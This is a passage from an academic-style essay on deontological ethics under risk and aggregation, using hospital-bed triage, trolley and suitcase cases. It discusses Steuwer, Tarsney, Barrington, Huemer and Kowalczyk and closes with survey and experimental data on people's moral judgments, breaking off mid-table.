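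Steuwer uses Gas against the ex post view. An ex post contractualist might rank people in each possible outcome from worst off to best off, and discount the complaint of whoever is worst off by the chance that this person is not harmed. In Guns, the worst-off Californian has a 63% chance of dying and so has a serious complaint. In Gas, the chance is 1 in 40 million and the complaint is trivial, although both cases lead to one death on average. The contractualist could add up forty million trivial complaints, but then she would also have to let millions of football fans outweigh one man in Scanlon's example. There, Jones (a different Jones) is suffering agonizing electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and we can help him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes.

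The possible wave of patients raises the same problem. If the patients have separate one in five chances of needing the bed, there is a 74% chance that at least one of them will need it, but if there is a one in five chance that they all arrive in a wave, that chance is only 20%. An ex post contractualist who discounts in this way gives the worst-off future patient a much weaker complaint in the wave case, even though refusing A saves 1.2 lives on average in both. Steuwer argues in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues* that limited aggregation also faces a dilemma if it relies on ex post claims.

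On Steuwer's view, the six have strong complaints if their fates are already fixed. Suppose a disease takes two weeks to go from infection to intensive care, and people's genes determine how badly it affects them. When A arrives, the patient due within the hour and the one due in ten days already have the disease. Both are certain to need the bed, so each has a complaint as strong as A's, even if nobody can name them. The other four have not caught it yet, and who does may depend on chance meetings next month. The two infected patients' complaints together outweigh A's if numbers count. If none of the six had caught the disease yet, the same view could favor A.

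Steuwer calls victims like the Californian in Dust "doomed" and victims like the one in Wheel "luckless". To show that the difference matters, he retells a story, possibly untrue, about Second World War pilots who had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Their commanders could have sent half of them on one-way flights with more bombs and less fuel, and kept the rest at home. Each pilot's chance of survival would have doubled, but the commanders rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks they were right not to doom anyone. The bioethicist Nir Eyal suggested a different explanation, that the commanders themselves would have been killing the pilots. Steuwer answers that his reaction would be the same if saboteurs had drained the fuel and the commanders merely failed to call the planes back.

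One objection to this view is that if the laws of physics fix everything in advance, nobody is merely luckless. Steuwer replies that chance can be real at the level of people and coins even if every particle follows fixed laws. A more troubling objection is that the distinction makes too much depend on how a disease works. Two outbreaks could send equally many people to the same hospital, and the hospital would have to treat A in one and refuse A in the other because only one disease worked through genes. Steuwer accepts such results because he thinks a luckless victim, for whom things could have gone the other way, has a weaker complaint. But this is little comfort to someone who is dying.

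Steuwer would still protect Bob's leg if the wheel killed ten Californians instead of one, but he also accepts that when small risks add up to enough expected deaths, we have to depart from what we could justify to each person. He compares this point to the threshold at which constraints can be overridden. This allows him to refuse A the bed when 1,440 lives depend on it, but he gives no number for the threshold, which threshold deontologists also have trouble doing.

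His view treats larger risks differently. He allows us to add up claims that are close enough in strength, and suggests that a 50% chance of death is close enough to certain death. If six named patients each have a 50% chance of needing the bed, their combined claims can therefore outweigh A's. When the same expected number of deaths is spread over 600,000 people, each person's claim is too weak to count.

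### The surprising case for refusing A

Eyal and Williams (2023) make the published argument closest to the base case in *When offering a patient beneficial treatment undermines public health*. They consider a COVID-19 patient who needs a long stay in intensive care when doctors have strong reason to expect the shortage to continue. Treating this patient will probably prevent several later patients from getting the shorter stays they need.

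Eyal and Williams argue that the consequentialist case for refusing the patient is more complicated than it seems, and that nonconsequentialism supports refusal more readily than one might assume. They also argue that both approaches would normally recommend refusal when it would directly and greatly improve public health. Finally, they discuss how hospitals should handle staff who conscientiously object to refusing patients.

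This is surprising because deontology is best known for protecting one person against the interests of many, and counting lives is usually the consequentialist's argument. But the constraints against killing or using A do not apply to refusing A a bed. A therefore has the same kind of claim to the bed as each of the six, and several nonconsequentialist arguments for counting people favor the larger group. A consequentialist, however, has to consider every effect of refusing A, including effects on staff and public trust, and some of these may favor treating A.

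Not every nonconsequentialist view supports this conclusion. On Frick's view, A gets the bed if nobody can identify the later patients at reasonable cost and each resident's risk is small. Steuwer's view may lead to the same answer as Eyal and Williams's in a pandemic, when some of the next patients already have the disease. Much therefore depends on how soon the later patients will come and how sure the doctors are.

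### The claims of the indefinite future

If patients who have not arrived can outweigh A, it is hard to say where their claims stop. People will keep falling ill for centuries, and they will far outnumber today's patients. A critic can object that their claims could use up any hospital's entire budget.

Suppose a hospital has $1 million and can save one life for every $100,000, so it can save ten people now. If it invests the money at 5% a year above inflation for 50 years, it will have about $11.5 million and can save 115. But the same argument for waiting will apply again after 50 years, so a hospital that always followed it would never treat anyone.

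Unlike money, a bed left empty today cannot be saved for a patient next year, so A competes only with people who will need the bed during the same 60 days. The objection still has some force, since a hospital that always has short-stay patients on the way may never admit anyone like A. But it applies mainly to resources that can be stored, such as money and stockpiled drugs.

Uncertainty weakens the argument for waiting. If there is a 5% chance each year that the money will be lost or become useless, a dollar growing at 5% is worth on average 1.05 × 0.95, or about 0.998, after a year, so waiting no longer does more good. A consequentialist can therefore treat people now without thinking that future lives matter less. If the chance of losing the money were 2%, however, waiting would again do more good.

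Contractualists have another answer. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran argues that people in the far future have only weak complaints against us, on both the ex ante and the ex post view, because we are so unsure how our acts will affect them. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she argues that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is a moral priority.

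This protects the hospital's budget, but it may also weaken the claims of the six. An ex ante contractualist who ignores tiny chances in the far future will also ignore each resident's tiny chance of needing the bed next month. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds a similar tension in public health between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He thinks the ex ante view captures many of our judgments about such cases but may not capture all of them.

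Steuwer's distinction can separate the two groups. Someone who already has the disease has a definite claim today, while nobody yet has a fixed fate that depends on what a hospital spends in fifty years. But under this distinction, only those of the six whose fate is already settled when A arrives have a full claim.

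## Risk, repeated choices and not knowing who will die

Doctors who kill A for a cure know that A will die, but most hospital decisions carry only some chance of killing. An anesthetic occasionally stops a healthy heart, and a drug that saves most patients may poison a few. Anyone who accepts a constraint against killing has to decide how it applies to such acts. Critics argue that every way of applying it leads to inconsistent advice.

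### How much risk an absolute ban allows

The option someone should choose, given what she knows, can differ from the one that would turn out best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a doctor, Jill, who can give a patient one of three drugs for a skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill doesn't know which. She should obviously prescribe A, although she knows that another drug would work better.

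Absolutists need a similar rule for someone who does not know whether her act will kill. If they forbid every act that might, Jill can hardly prescribe anything, since any drug might cause a fatal reaction. If they forbid only acts that are certain to kill, the ban will almost never apply, because a surgeon who cuts out A's heart could point to a tiny chance that A will survive. The obvious compromise is to forbid an act when the chance that it breaks the constraint reaches some threshold, which is a level of confidence rather than a number of lives saved.

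Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) raises a problem for this compromise. Two skiers are heading down a mountain by different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. Your moral theory lets you kill a murderer to save his victims, but it absolutely forbids killing an innocent person, even one who endangers others without knowing it. You are not sure whether the skiers know they are endangering anyone.

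Suppose you may shoot someone only if you are at least 95% sure that he is a murderer. You are 96% sure of this about each of two skiers, and your evidence about one has no bearing on whether the other is a murderer.

1. You may shoot the first skier, because 96% is above the threshold.
2. You may shoot the second skier for the same reason.
3. The chance that both are murderers is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, so you may not shoot both.

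The rule permits shooting each skier but forbids shooting both. The result is worse if your theory says that you *ought* to stop murderers when you are sure enough, because then you ought to shoot each skier but ought not to shoot both. Jackson and Smith add that a very good marksman could hit both skiers with one bullet. It would be absurd to forbid that shot but allow the marksman to kill the same two skiers with two bullets.

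Hospitals repeat risky acts every day. If an operation has a 1% chance of killing the patient, and a surgeon may take a risk of up to 5%, she may perform any one operation. But if she operates on six patients in a week, the chance that at least one dies is almost 6%, so applying the 5% limit to the whole week would forbid her from performing all six operations.

### Whose risk counts

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in 2008 that the problem disappears if the constraint rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. The first skier can object to the 4% chance that you will kill him although he is innocent, but he cannot object on his own behalf to the second skier's risk. Nobody faces an 8% risk, so nobody has an objection strong enough to rule out shooting both, and the number of bullets makes no difference.

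This reply fits the idea that the doctors owe it to A not to kill A. But suppose there are 25 skiers, exactly one of whom is innocent, but you don't know which. Each has a 4% chance of being the innocent one, so none has a strong enough objection. Yet if you shoot all 25, you are certain to kill an innocent person. An absolutist who allows this allows a certain killing in order to save 250 people, as long as nobody knows who the victim is. Ex ante contractualism has the same difficulty with risks spread over many people.

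In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney uses a principle called stochastic dominance to try to explain where the threshold comes from. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives you at least as good a chance of reaching every level of success, and a better chance of reaching some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates the first because both give you an even chance of at least $1, but only the second gives you any chance of $2.

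In Tarsney's example, you have tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. An absolutist about promises will rank the possible results as follows, from best to worst:

- you promised, and you paint;
- you did not promise, and you enjoy the game;
- you did not promise, and you paint anyway;
- you promised, and you go to the game.

If there is a 50% chance that you promised, painting gives you a 50% chance of the best result and a 50% chance of the third best. Going to the game gives you a 50% chance of the second best and a 50% chance of the worst, so painting dominates. If the chance that you promised is 49%, you are slightly more likely to get one of the top two results by going to the game, so painting no longer dominates. The threshold of exactly 50% follows from a principle that is very hard to reject.

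A 50% threshold is far too lax for killing. As Tarsney admits, a judge should not punish a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. He replies that dominance sets only a minimum, and that deontologists may have other grounds for being more cautious. But they would have to explain why those grounds require a doctor to be 95% sure rather than 90%, so the original question remains for the constraints that matter most.

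Tarsney answers the skier problem by arguing that the level of risk determines only whether a single choice is right. A combination of choices has no threshold of its own, so if you may shoot each skier, you may shoot both. In defense, he points out that deontologists already refuse to trade one choice against another. They think you should not tell a lie now even to avoid telling five equally bad lies later. He also thinks that the marksman with one bullet makes two choices, as would someone who pressed one button that both told a friend a white lie and stole $1,000 for charity.

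This becomes awkward if the marksman can only shoot both skiers or neither. He then has one choice, with a 92% chance of killing only murderers, and the rule forbids it. So he may kill both with one bullet only if he could also have killed them separately. Tarsney accepts this as a real cost, but he argues with a chain of small steps that absolutists will have to pay at least as much somewhere:

1. Someone may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people.
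2. A thousand people may each do this, with different potential victims and different groups to save.
3. One person may do it a thousand times in her life.
4. She may do it a thousand times at once.
5. She may do it by pressing one master button that has the same effect as the thousand separate buttons.
6. She may press the master button even if the separate buttons do not exist.
7. She may press it even if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die.
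8. She may press it even if she knows their names.

By the second step, the chance that at least one innocent person dies is about 99.996%. By the last step, she is knowingly killing ten innocent people to save 10,000, which an absolutist must forbid. Tarsney thinks the least bad option is to reject the sixth step, which means accepting that it matters whether the thousand separate buttons exist. That is hard to believe, but rejecting any of the other steps seems no easier.

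Threshold deontologists have a much simpler answer. If you must save 1,000 people to justify killing someone for certain, you could justify a 1% risk of killing by saving ten. Every step in the chain then meets the standard exactly. With the skiers, a 4% risk would require saving 40 people, and each shot saves only ten, so you may not take either shot. If each avalanche threatened 50 people, you could take both. The parts and the whole don't conflict, because the risks and benefits add up together. Tarsney objects that multiplying wrongs by probabilities gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. This may not trouble someone who accepts a threshold in lives, since she has already agreed to compare killings with rescues.

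### Putting duty before value

Absolutists who keep killing and benefits on separate scales can still use probabilities on the scale for duty. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes a two-stage way of choosing. You first score each act by multiplying how badly it might violate a duty by the probability that it will, and rule out any act that scores too badly. You then choose the remaining act with the best expected results.

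In his illustration, killing someone scores −10 million and the cut-off is −1,000, so the largest acceptable risk of killing one person is one in 10,000. An anesthetic with a one in a million chance of killing scores −10, and doctors may use it if it does enough good. One with a one in a thousand chance scores −10,000, and they may not use it however much good it would do. Unlike a simple limit on probability, this rule also takes into account how many people might die. A one in a million chance of killing a thousand people also scores −10,000, so it is ruled out.

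*Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023), which proposes the model for AI systems, changes the first stage by rounding the duty scores. The agent chooses the act with the best rounded score and uses expected value to break ties. This helps when every option is dangerous. Suppose two treatments both carry a large risk of killing, and one is very slightly riskier but would also cure billions of headaches. A rule that always chose the smaller risk would ignore the headaches. After rounding, the two treatments will usually tie on duty, and the benefit of curing the headaches can break the tie.

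Repeated acts are still a problem for the model. Someone could split an act that is certain to kill into a thousand steps, each with a one in a thousand chance of causing the death, and round each risk to zero. Barrington suggests rounding less generously for people who have already taken risks. But a surgeon who has had a busy year might then have to refuse an operation in December that a new colleague would be allowed to perform. Tarsney finds such a lifetime budget for moral risk implausible, because the patient in December is no different.

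Barrington also describes cases in which ignorance makes an act permissible. In one case, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers has a bullet in it. If the bullet is in position, firing will kill Amber, and not firing will lead to many other deaths. Otherwise, firing will only frighten her, and not firing will have no effect.

| What Ronnie does | The bullet is in position (1%) | It is not (99%) |
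|---|---|---|
| Fires | He kills Amber | Amber gets a fright |
| Does not fire | Many people die | Nothing happens |

If a 1% risk of killing is acceptable and enough lives depend on the shot, Ronnie should fire. But if he knew that the bullet was in position, he would have to refrain from firing, and if he knew that it was not, he would have no reason to fire. This violates the sure-thing principle, according to which you should do something if you ought to do it whichever way an unknown fact turns out.

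Barrington explains that if Ronnie were certain the bullet was in position, he would have a duty not to fire, and if he were certain there was no bullet, he would lose his reason to fire. While he is unsure, he has the reason without the duty. This is coherent, but it gives him a motive not to check the revolver, because if he finds the bullet in position, he must let many people die.

Absolutists may even be able to create the ignorance they need. Suppose that killing A in the hospital case would save a million people. Doctors who follow Barrington's model may not kill A, but they could toss fourteen coins and kill A only if all of them land heads. The chance of that is one in 16,384, so the plan scores about −610, which is above the cut-off. It saves 61 people on average, so under the model they should choose it. Barrington finds it hard to justify letting someone randomize over a forbidden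 act.

An absolutist can reply that if the coins all land heads, the doctors must refuse to go on, because they would then be certain to kill A, so the toss achieves nothing. The doctors could avoid this by having a machine toss the coins and carry out the killing. The absolutist then has to explain why setting up the machine is worse than using an anesthetic that is equally likely to kill. She can say that the doctors intend A's death if the coins land heads, while nobody who gives an anesthetic intends a death. I think this describes the difference correctly, but it means that the probability of death is only part of what matters.

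### Two wrongs that help everyone

Threshold deontologists can avoid most of these puzzles about probability. *A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (Huemer 2009) presents a problem that affects them too and involves no uncertainty. Huemer argues against the view that some ways of harming a person are wrong even when they give somebody else a somewhat greater benefit of the same kind. Almost every deontologist accepts this view, whatever she thinks about harming one person to save a million.

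Mary works in a prison where two prisoners, Paul and Rosa, are being unjustly tortured with electric current. She cannot stop it, but she can turn two dials. One dial increases Paul's pain by one unit and reduces Rosa's by two. The other increases Rosa's by one and reduces Paul's by two. Both prisoners start with three units of pain. Turning only the first dial leaves Paul with four units and Rosa with one, turning only the second leaves Paul with one and Rosa with four, and turning both leaves each with two.

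| What Mary turns | Effect on Paul | Effect on Rosa | Pain afterwards (Paul, Rosa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither dial | None | None | 3, 3 |
| Paul's dial only | 1 worse | 2 better | 4, 1 |
| Rosa's dial only | 2 better | 1 worse | 1, 4 |
| Both dials | 1 better | 1 better | 2, 2 |

Huemer argues:

1. If it is wrong to do one thing, and wrong to do another given that you do the first, then it is wrong to do both.
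2. If the constraint holds, it is wrong to turn Paul's dial, because this hurts Paul as a means of helping Rosa.
3. If the constraint holds, it is also wrong to turn Rosa's dial given that Mary turns Paul's, because this hurts Rosa as a means of helping Paul.
4. So if the constraint holds, it is wrong to turn both dials.
5. But it is not wrong to turn both dials, because both prisoners end up in less pain and nobody else is affected.
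6. So the constraint does not hold.

The words "given that you do the first" matter when two acts are wrong separately but not together. Cutting either wire of a bomb alone might set it off, while cutting both at once makes it safe. The principle does not forbid cutting both, because cutting the blue wire is not wrong given that you are cutting the red one.

The most natural reply is that Paul would agree to Mary turning his dial if she also turned Rosa's, and Rosa would agree on the matching condition. Neither act would then be wrong, and steps 2 and 3 would be false. Huemer answers that the prisoners might refuse. Paul, who deserves no torture, might agree only to the option that is best for him, in which Mary turns Rosa's dial alone. If Rosa likewise agrees only to her best option, Mary is not permitted to turn either dial, although both prisoners would rather she turned both than neither.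 Similarly, you might prefer being punched by a mugger to being shot, but still not consent to the punch.

I think a deontologist can accept that result more easily than Huemer suggests. Suppose doctors could take tissue from each of two patients to treat the other. Giving tissue shortens a patient's life by one year and receiving it adds two, so both would live a year longer. If both patients refuse, most of us think the doctors must not operate, because people may turn down operations that would benefit them. In that case step 5 is false. If the patients agree to the exchange, or are unconscious and would surely agree, steps 2 and 3 are false instead. All the steps seem true together in Huemer's case partly because we imagine two prisoners who would be grateful for Mary's help.

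Another way to deny steps 2 and 3 is to say that an act is not wrong if it is an essential part of a set of acts that benefits everyone affected. Huemer objects that this exception is ad hoc and has strange results. Suppose Paul's pain is at four and Rosa's at one, and Mary finds only Rosa's dial. Turning it would be wrong if somebody else had caused the difference. But if Mary herself had turned Paul's dial earlier, the exception would allow her to turn Rosa's. If she had lost her memory, she would have to find out who turned Paul's dial before deciding whether to turn Rosa's. Huemer finds it very implausible that Rosa's rights could depend on who turned Paul's dial.

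Huemer also imagines that Mary turns only Paul's dial and then changes jobs. Ten years later, she meets the same two prisoners in another prison and turns only Rosa's dial. Deontologists will say that she acts wrongly both times. Huemer sees no reason to change the verdict if we shorten the delay from ten years to one second.

A deontologist can reply that what matters is whether Mary is carrying out a single plan that is good for both prisoners, not how long she waits between acts. She is doing so in the original case, but not when she acts ten years apart without such a plan. What we may do often depends on what we set out to do or agreed to earlier, so it is not so strange that a Mary who has lost her memory would need to ask about her earlier plans. A drawback of this reply is that two people could turn the same dials with the same results, and only one of them would act rightly. People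 who accept the doctrine of double effect already think intentions can make this kind of difference. Those who base constraints only on the victims' rights have a harder time explaining it.

Huemer concludes that consequentialism is the only natural way to avoid the paradox, since a consequentialist can approve of turning each dial separately. This solves the paradox, but it also means approving when Mary turns only one dial.

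### Three people in suitcases

*People in Suitcases* (Kowalczyk 2023) combines uncertainty with repeated choices. Three people, Dana, Eli and Fay, are each inside a closed suitcase. One suitcase is on a footbridge, and the other two are on the track below, where a trolley will hit them. You can stop the trolley by pushing the suitcase off the bridge, which will kill whoever is inside. Neither you nor they know who is where.

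Each of the three people has a 2/3 chance of dying if you do nothing and a 1/3 chance if you push. All three would want you to push, although pushing kills someone as a means of saving others. Ex ante deontology is the view that you may break a constraint when doing so is in everyone's interest, given what is known beforehand. Ex post deontology is the view that you may not push even in that case, because you will still be killing someone.

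Richard Chappell discusses Julian Savulescu's hospital version in *Savulescu's Epidemic* (2013). An epidemic makes people unconscious, and only one patient in six will recover without treatment. A day after patients fall ill, a test can identify those with the antibodies they need to survive. Extracting the antibodies from one of these patients can save five others but kills the donor. Extraction raises the chance of survival for each person who falls ill from one in six to five in six.

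Chappell thinks extraction is clearly the better policy. In Transplant, we can easily picture ourselves as the healthy visitor and other people as the sick, but here luck alone decides who would recover. He argues that everyone would rationally vote for extraction before the epidemic, and that the lucky ones would be guilty of special pleading if they refused afterwards.

A commenter on Chappell's post said he would not kill one patient to save five, but as a dictator he would kill a billion to save five billion, because constraints have thresholds. Chappell answered that thresholds usually depend on how many people each killing saves, which is five in both cases. A threshold deontologist who counts lives per victim has to agree, and should oppose extraction at either scale if her threshold is higher than five.

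Another commenter proposed a voluntary scheme. People who joined would receive antibodies if they needed them and would give up their lives if they had them, while everyone else would take their chances. Chappell found this more comfortable but supposed that there was no time to ask people. In that case, he thought, the government should impose the scheme that everyone had reason to join. The commenter disagreed and asked whether the president could impose it if a reliable brain scan showed that 90% of people would refuse. Chappell's argument depends heavily on what counts as "rational". People may reasonably care about more than their chance of survival, and a policy can maximize that chance without their consent.

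### Once the doctors know the name

The epidemic also illustrates Kowalczyk's main objection to ex ante deontology. Before the tests, extraction improves everyone's chances of survival. Once the results show that A has the antibodies, extraction would reduce A's chance of survival from 100% to zero. The ex ante deontologist may therefore adopt the policy before the tests but must refuse to carry it out afterwards, even though she knew when she adopted it that the tests would identify who had the antibodies.

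Starting an act and then abandoning it can do harm as well as waste effort. In Kowalczyk's example, the suitcase on the footbridge is so heavy that pushing it off takes an hour, and after half an hour you will see who is inside. An ex ante deontologist will start to push and then stop, which leaves the person inside mildly traumatized and saves nobody.

She might try to avoid this by predicting her own later choices and never starting, a strategy called sophisticated choice. Kowalczyk changes the example so that this strategy also goes wrong. You can push the suitcase off at noon, before anyone knows who is where, or wait until one o'clock, when everyone will have looked out. If you push at noon, the two survivors will have to listen to an hour of screaming. Waiting and then pushing would be better for them and worse for no one. But you know that you will refuse to push at one o'clock, so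 you push at noon. Similarly, the hospital in the epidemic might choose an automatic procedure that extracts antibodies without revealing names, even if it hurts the survivors and a procedure that reveals names would not.

Resolute choice means making the best plan at the start and sticking to it. You could decide at noon to push at one o'clock, and do it even after seeing that Dana is on the bridge. But a plan made long ago could then justify killing an identified person today. If you had predicted in 1990 that you would face this choice in 2020, it would matter whether you had also predicted who would be on the bridge. Kowalczyk finds this hard to believe. He adds that we could no longer trust our judgment that pushing a particular person is wrong, since some earlier plan might have made it right.

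The 2026 blog post *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, which summarizes and extends Kowalczyk's paper, goes further and argues that a resolute ex ante deontologist should promise to kill one person whenever that would save several, and so become a consequentialist in practice, because the promise improves everyone's chances today. In the base case, seven people know that one of them will be the healthy visitor and six will be ill. If they agree that the doctors should kill the visitor, each person's risk of death falls from 6/7 to 1/7.

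Real people do not have equal chances. One of Chappell's commenters pointed out that a young, healthy person might expect to do better without extraction. That limits how often such a promise would benefit everyone, but a deontologist who relies on this inequality has to accept that killing A would be permissible if the chances were equal.

### The price of refusing

Ex post deontologists refuse to push from the beginning, so they never have to change their minds when the suitcases open. But they have to tell Dana, Eli and Fay that not pushing will leave each of them with twice the risk of death that pushing would.

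The blog post describes an argument by Caspar Hare that makes refusal harder to defend. A second track runs beside the first, with its own trolley, footbridge and three suitcases, all full of sand. Each person has a button. Dana's button moves her to the matching position on the second track and topples whatever is on the second footbridge, which stops the second trolley. She then dies only if she was on the bridge, so her risk falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and nobody else's changes. It seems clear that you should press it, and then Eli's and Fay's for the same reason. But once you have pressed all three, everyone is on the second track, and the person on the bridge has died stopping the trolley that would have killed the other two, so you have done the same thing as pushing the suitcase.

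An ex post deontologist might answer that one person's body saves the others only after you have pressed more than one button. She must then refuse to press some button that makes one person safer and affects nobody else. Kowalczyk shows that this refusal creates a cycle. Moving one person is better than moving nobody, moving two is better than moving one, and moving all three is better than moving two, but on her view moving nobody is better than moving all three.

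In another of his examples, a timer controls who moves, and you have five options.

| When you stop the timer | Who moves to the second track | Extra effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Nobody | The survivor is mildly traumatized |
| 12:30 | Dana, Eli and Fay | None |
| 13:00 | Dana and Eli | None |
| 13:30 | Dana | None |
| Never | Nobody | None |

Someone who plans ahead will reason backwards. At 13:30 she would stop the timer for Dana's sake, so at 13:00 she would stop it for Eli's, and at 12:30 for Fay's. But stopping it at 12:30 amounts to pushing the suitcase, so she has to stop it at noon. Compared with never stopping the timer, this leaves one person traumatized and helps nobody.

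The blog post adds a medical case in which nine of ten patients in comas have a fatal disease, and nobody knows which one is healthy. A drug will save the nine but kill the healthy patient. Surely the doctor should treat all ten, even though this is certain to kill one of them. The author doubts that an ex post deontologist can explain the difference between the drug case and the suitcase case.

Deontologists who accept the use account can explain quite easily why the doctor's case differs from the suitcase case and the epidemic. The doctor gives each patient the drug for that patient's own sake, and the healthy patient's death does nothing to save the others. In the suitcase case and the epidemic, the victim's body saves the others. Deontologists who accept only the killing account have a harder problem, because the doctor and the person who pushes the suitcase both cause a death by their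 own acts.

### When everyone knows who is where

Kowalczyk also argues that deontologists have a similar problem without any uncertainty. Dana, Eli and Fay are now visible, and a mechanism keeps rotating them onto the footbridge, first Dana, then Eli, then Fay, then Dana again. Each time, you can either push whoever is on the bridge or leave, which stops the mechanism and lets the two people on the track die. If you leave at the start, Dana survives but is mildly traumatized.

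| Option | Who dies | Why it seems better than the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | Eli and Fay | You do not kill Dana |
| Push Dana | Dana | Fay lives |
| Leave when Eli is on the bridge | Dana and Fay | You do not kill Eli |
| Push Eli | Eli | Dana lives |
| Leave when Fay is on the bridge | Dana and Eli | You do not kill Fay |
| Push Fay | Fay | Eli lives |
| Wait until Dana is back on the bridge | Eli and Fay | Compared with the first row, Dana avoids the trauma |

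Three of the seven comparisons rely on the constraint. The other four rely on the principle that an option is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Together they make every option seem worse than some other, so you cannot always follow both the constraint and the principle.

A deontologist can give up the second principle when the better option involves killing. She may then wait, or leave while Eli or Fay is on the bridge, but may not push anyone. This is consistent, but if she waits, Eli and Fay both die, and pushing Fay would have saved Eli while leaving Fay no worse off than waiting did. She can reply that Fay was not bound to die, since the deontologist could have left while Fay was on the bridge. The blog post strengthens the objection by supposing that being pushed is less painful than being left on the track. Fay would then rather be pushed than left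 there.

Kowalczyk concludes that we must choose between commonsense deontology and a more consequentialist morality, and he recommends the latter. Some readers of the 2026 post were not persuaded, and one thought it merely restated the core of deontology, which has always forbidden some acts that would leave people better off. This is a fair reply to the complaint that deontologists sometimes reject what is best overall, but in Kowalczyk's cases the people who lose are those the constraint is supposed to protect, and nobody gains.

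Another reader defended rules because they build trust and protect us from our own biased reasoning, considerations the suitcase cases leave out. The post's author agreed but called this a consequentialist reason for following rules. Others objected that no one ever faces such a situation with such exact knowledge. That is a good reason not to base hospital policy directly on these cases, but it does not answer the charge of inconsistency, since a principle that gives conflicting advice in a simple case may also do so in complicated ones, where the conflict is harder to notice.

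The most interesting objection was that pushing is not better for everyone, even in expectation. The person in the suitcase on the bridge will live if you do nothing and die if you push. You can already refer to the victim as "the person on the bridge", even without knowing their name. Steuwer's distinction between doomed and luckless victims supports this objection, because the positions are settled before you act. On that approach, you might have to leave the suitcase alone, but before a random wheel assigned the places, you could agree to push.

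Deontologists face the difficulty that the person on the bridge, who does not know where they are, also wants you to push. In the epidemic, the patient with the antibodies is in the same position before the test. A deontologist who refuses to extract the antibodies has to say that this patient's complaint outweighs what the patient would have asked for, even though the complaint depends on a fact that nobody yet knows.

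## What surveys and experiments show about people's judgments

Critics and defenders of deontology both rely on intuitive reactions to cases, often after asking only a few colleagues. Critics find it absurd to spare one person when a billion will die as a result, and everyone Thomson asked agreed that the surgeon in Transplant must not operate. Researchers have since put similar cases to thousands of people. Their results can refute a claim that everyone agrees about a case and show which details affect people's judgments.

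### Switching and pushing

Much of the research compares the switch case with Footbridge, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Footbridge resembles Transplant because both involve using one person's body to save five others.

In late 2020, 1,785 academic philosophers, 23% of those invited, completed an online survey that included the switch and Footbridge cases. In the switch case, 63% thought one ought to turn the trolley and 13% thought one ought not to. In Footbridge, 22% favored pushing and 56% opposed it. In each case, the rest gave some other answer. More than half of these philosophers therefore hold the view that consequentialists call absurd, but deontologists cannot say that everyone finds pushing wrong.

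Some philosophers had answered the same questions in 2009. Their largest shift on any question between the two surveys was toward leaving the switch alone, the position Thomson adopted in 2008. Respondents were not asked for their reasons, so her argument may not have influenced them.

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analyzed answers from 70,000 visitors to a website used mainly to study the ethics of self-driving cars. Each visitor saw Switch, Loop and Footbridge in random order and chose what a man in blue should do in each.

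| Case | What happens to the one | Philosophers who would act | Website visitors who would act (average of countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Dies on the side track as a side effect | 63% | 81% |
| Loop | Dies on a side track, where his body stops the trolley | Not asked | 72% |
| Footbridge | Dies when the man in blue pushes him in front of the trolley | 22% | 51% |

Visitors in every country favored acting most often in Switch and least often in Footbridge. This is good evidence that the order is very widespread, although an earlier project with much smaller samples found slightly more support for Loop than for Switch in two of 19 countries. The percentages themselves are a less reliable guide to public opinion, because of the roughly 20,000 visitors who described themselves in an optional questionnaire, three-quarters were men and three-quarters were under 32.

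The use account predicts a gap between Switch and Loop, since the workman's body saves the others in Loop but not in Switch. The gap was only nine points, compared with 21 between Loop and Footbridge. Footbridge adds physical force. It also endangers someone the trolley could not otherwise have reached, which matters on Thomson's account of redirecting threats. We cannot tell from these three cases which of these differences people care about.

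Support was also higher in countries where people find it easier to form new relationships, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 for the three cases. Awad and colleagues suggest that where people cannot easily replace their friends, they avoid opinions that might put others off. Earlier experiments had found that people trust someone less if that person endorses sacrificing one to save several, although a later study, *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, reports exceptions. If patients react to doctors in the same way, these findings give some support to the rule consequentialist's prediction that people would fear a hospital that killed visitors. They also mean that some respondents may give the answer that makes them look trustworthy.

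Answers also depend on whether people are asked if an act is acceptable or if it is required. According to *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, most participants judged turning the trolley "acceptable" but not "required", whereas utilitarians think it is required. People who would turn the trolley may therefore be acting on a permission that most deontologists also accept.

### How many lives people require

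Refusing to kill one person to save five is consistent with absolutism or with a threshold of fifty lives, and agreeing is consistent with utilitarianism or with a threshold of three. *Sidetracked by trolleys* uses this point to criticize psychologists who call any willingness to sacrifice someone "utilitarian". The paper predicts that most people would push the man in the footbridge case to save a thousand lives, or even dozens.

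Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014), in *Efficient Kill–Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism*, varied how many lives killing one person would save, and found that people accepted the killing more readily when the number was much larger, such as 500. But in some of their stories, including one in which a rescuer cuts a falling climber's rope, the victim would have died with everyone else if nobody had acted, so these stories do not clearly test the constraint against killing.

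Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues made this criticism in *Beyond killing one to save five* (2023) and wrote stories in which the victims would otherwise live. In their first experiment, 110 people each judged one version of a plan by a man called Harry, who can save a group from a terrorist attack only if one or more bystanders die.

| Harry's plan | Expected lives saved per life taken | Share in favor |
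|---|---|---|
| Kill 99 to save 100 | About 1 | 27% |
| Kill 1 to save 2 | 2 | 48% |
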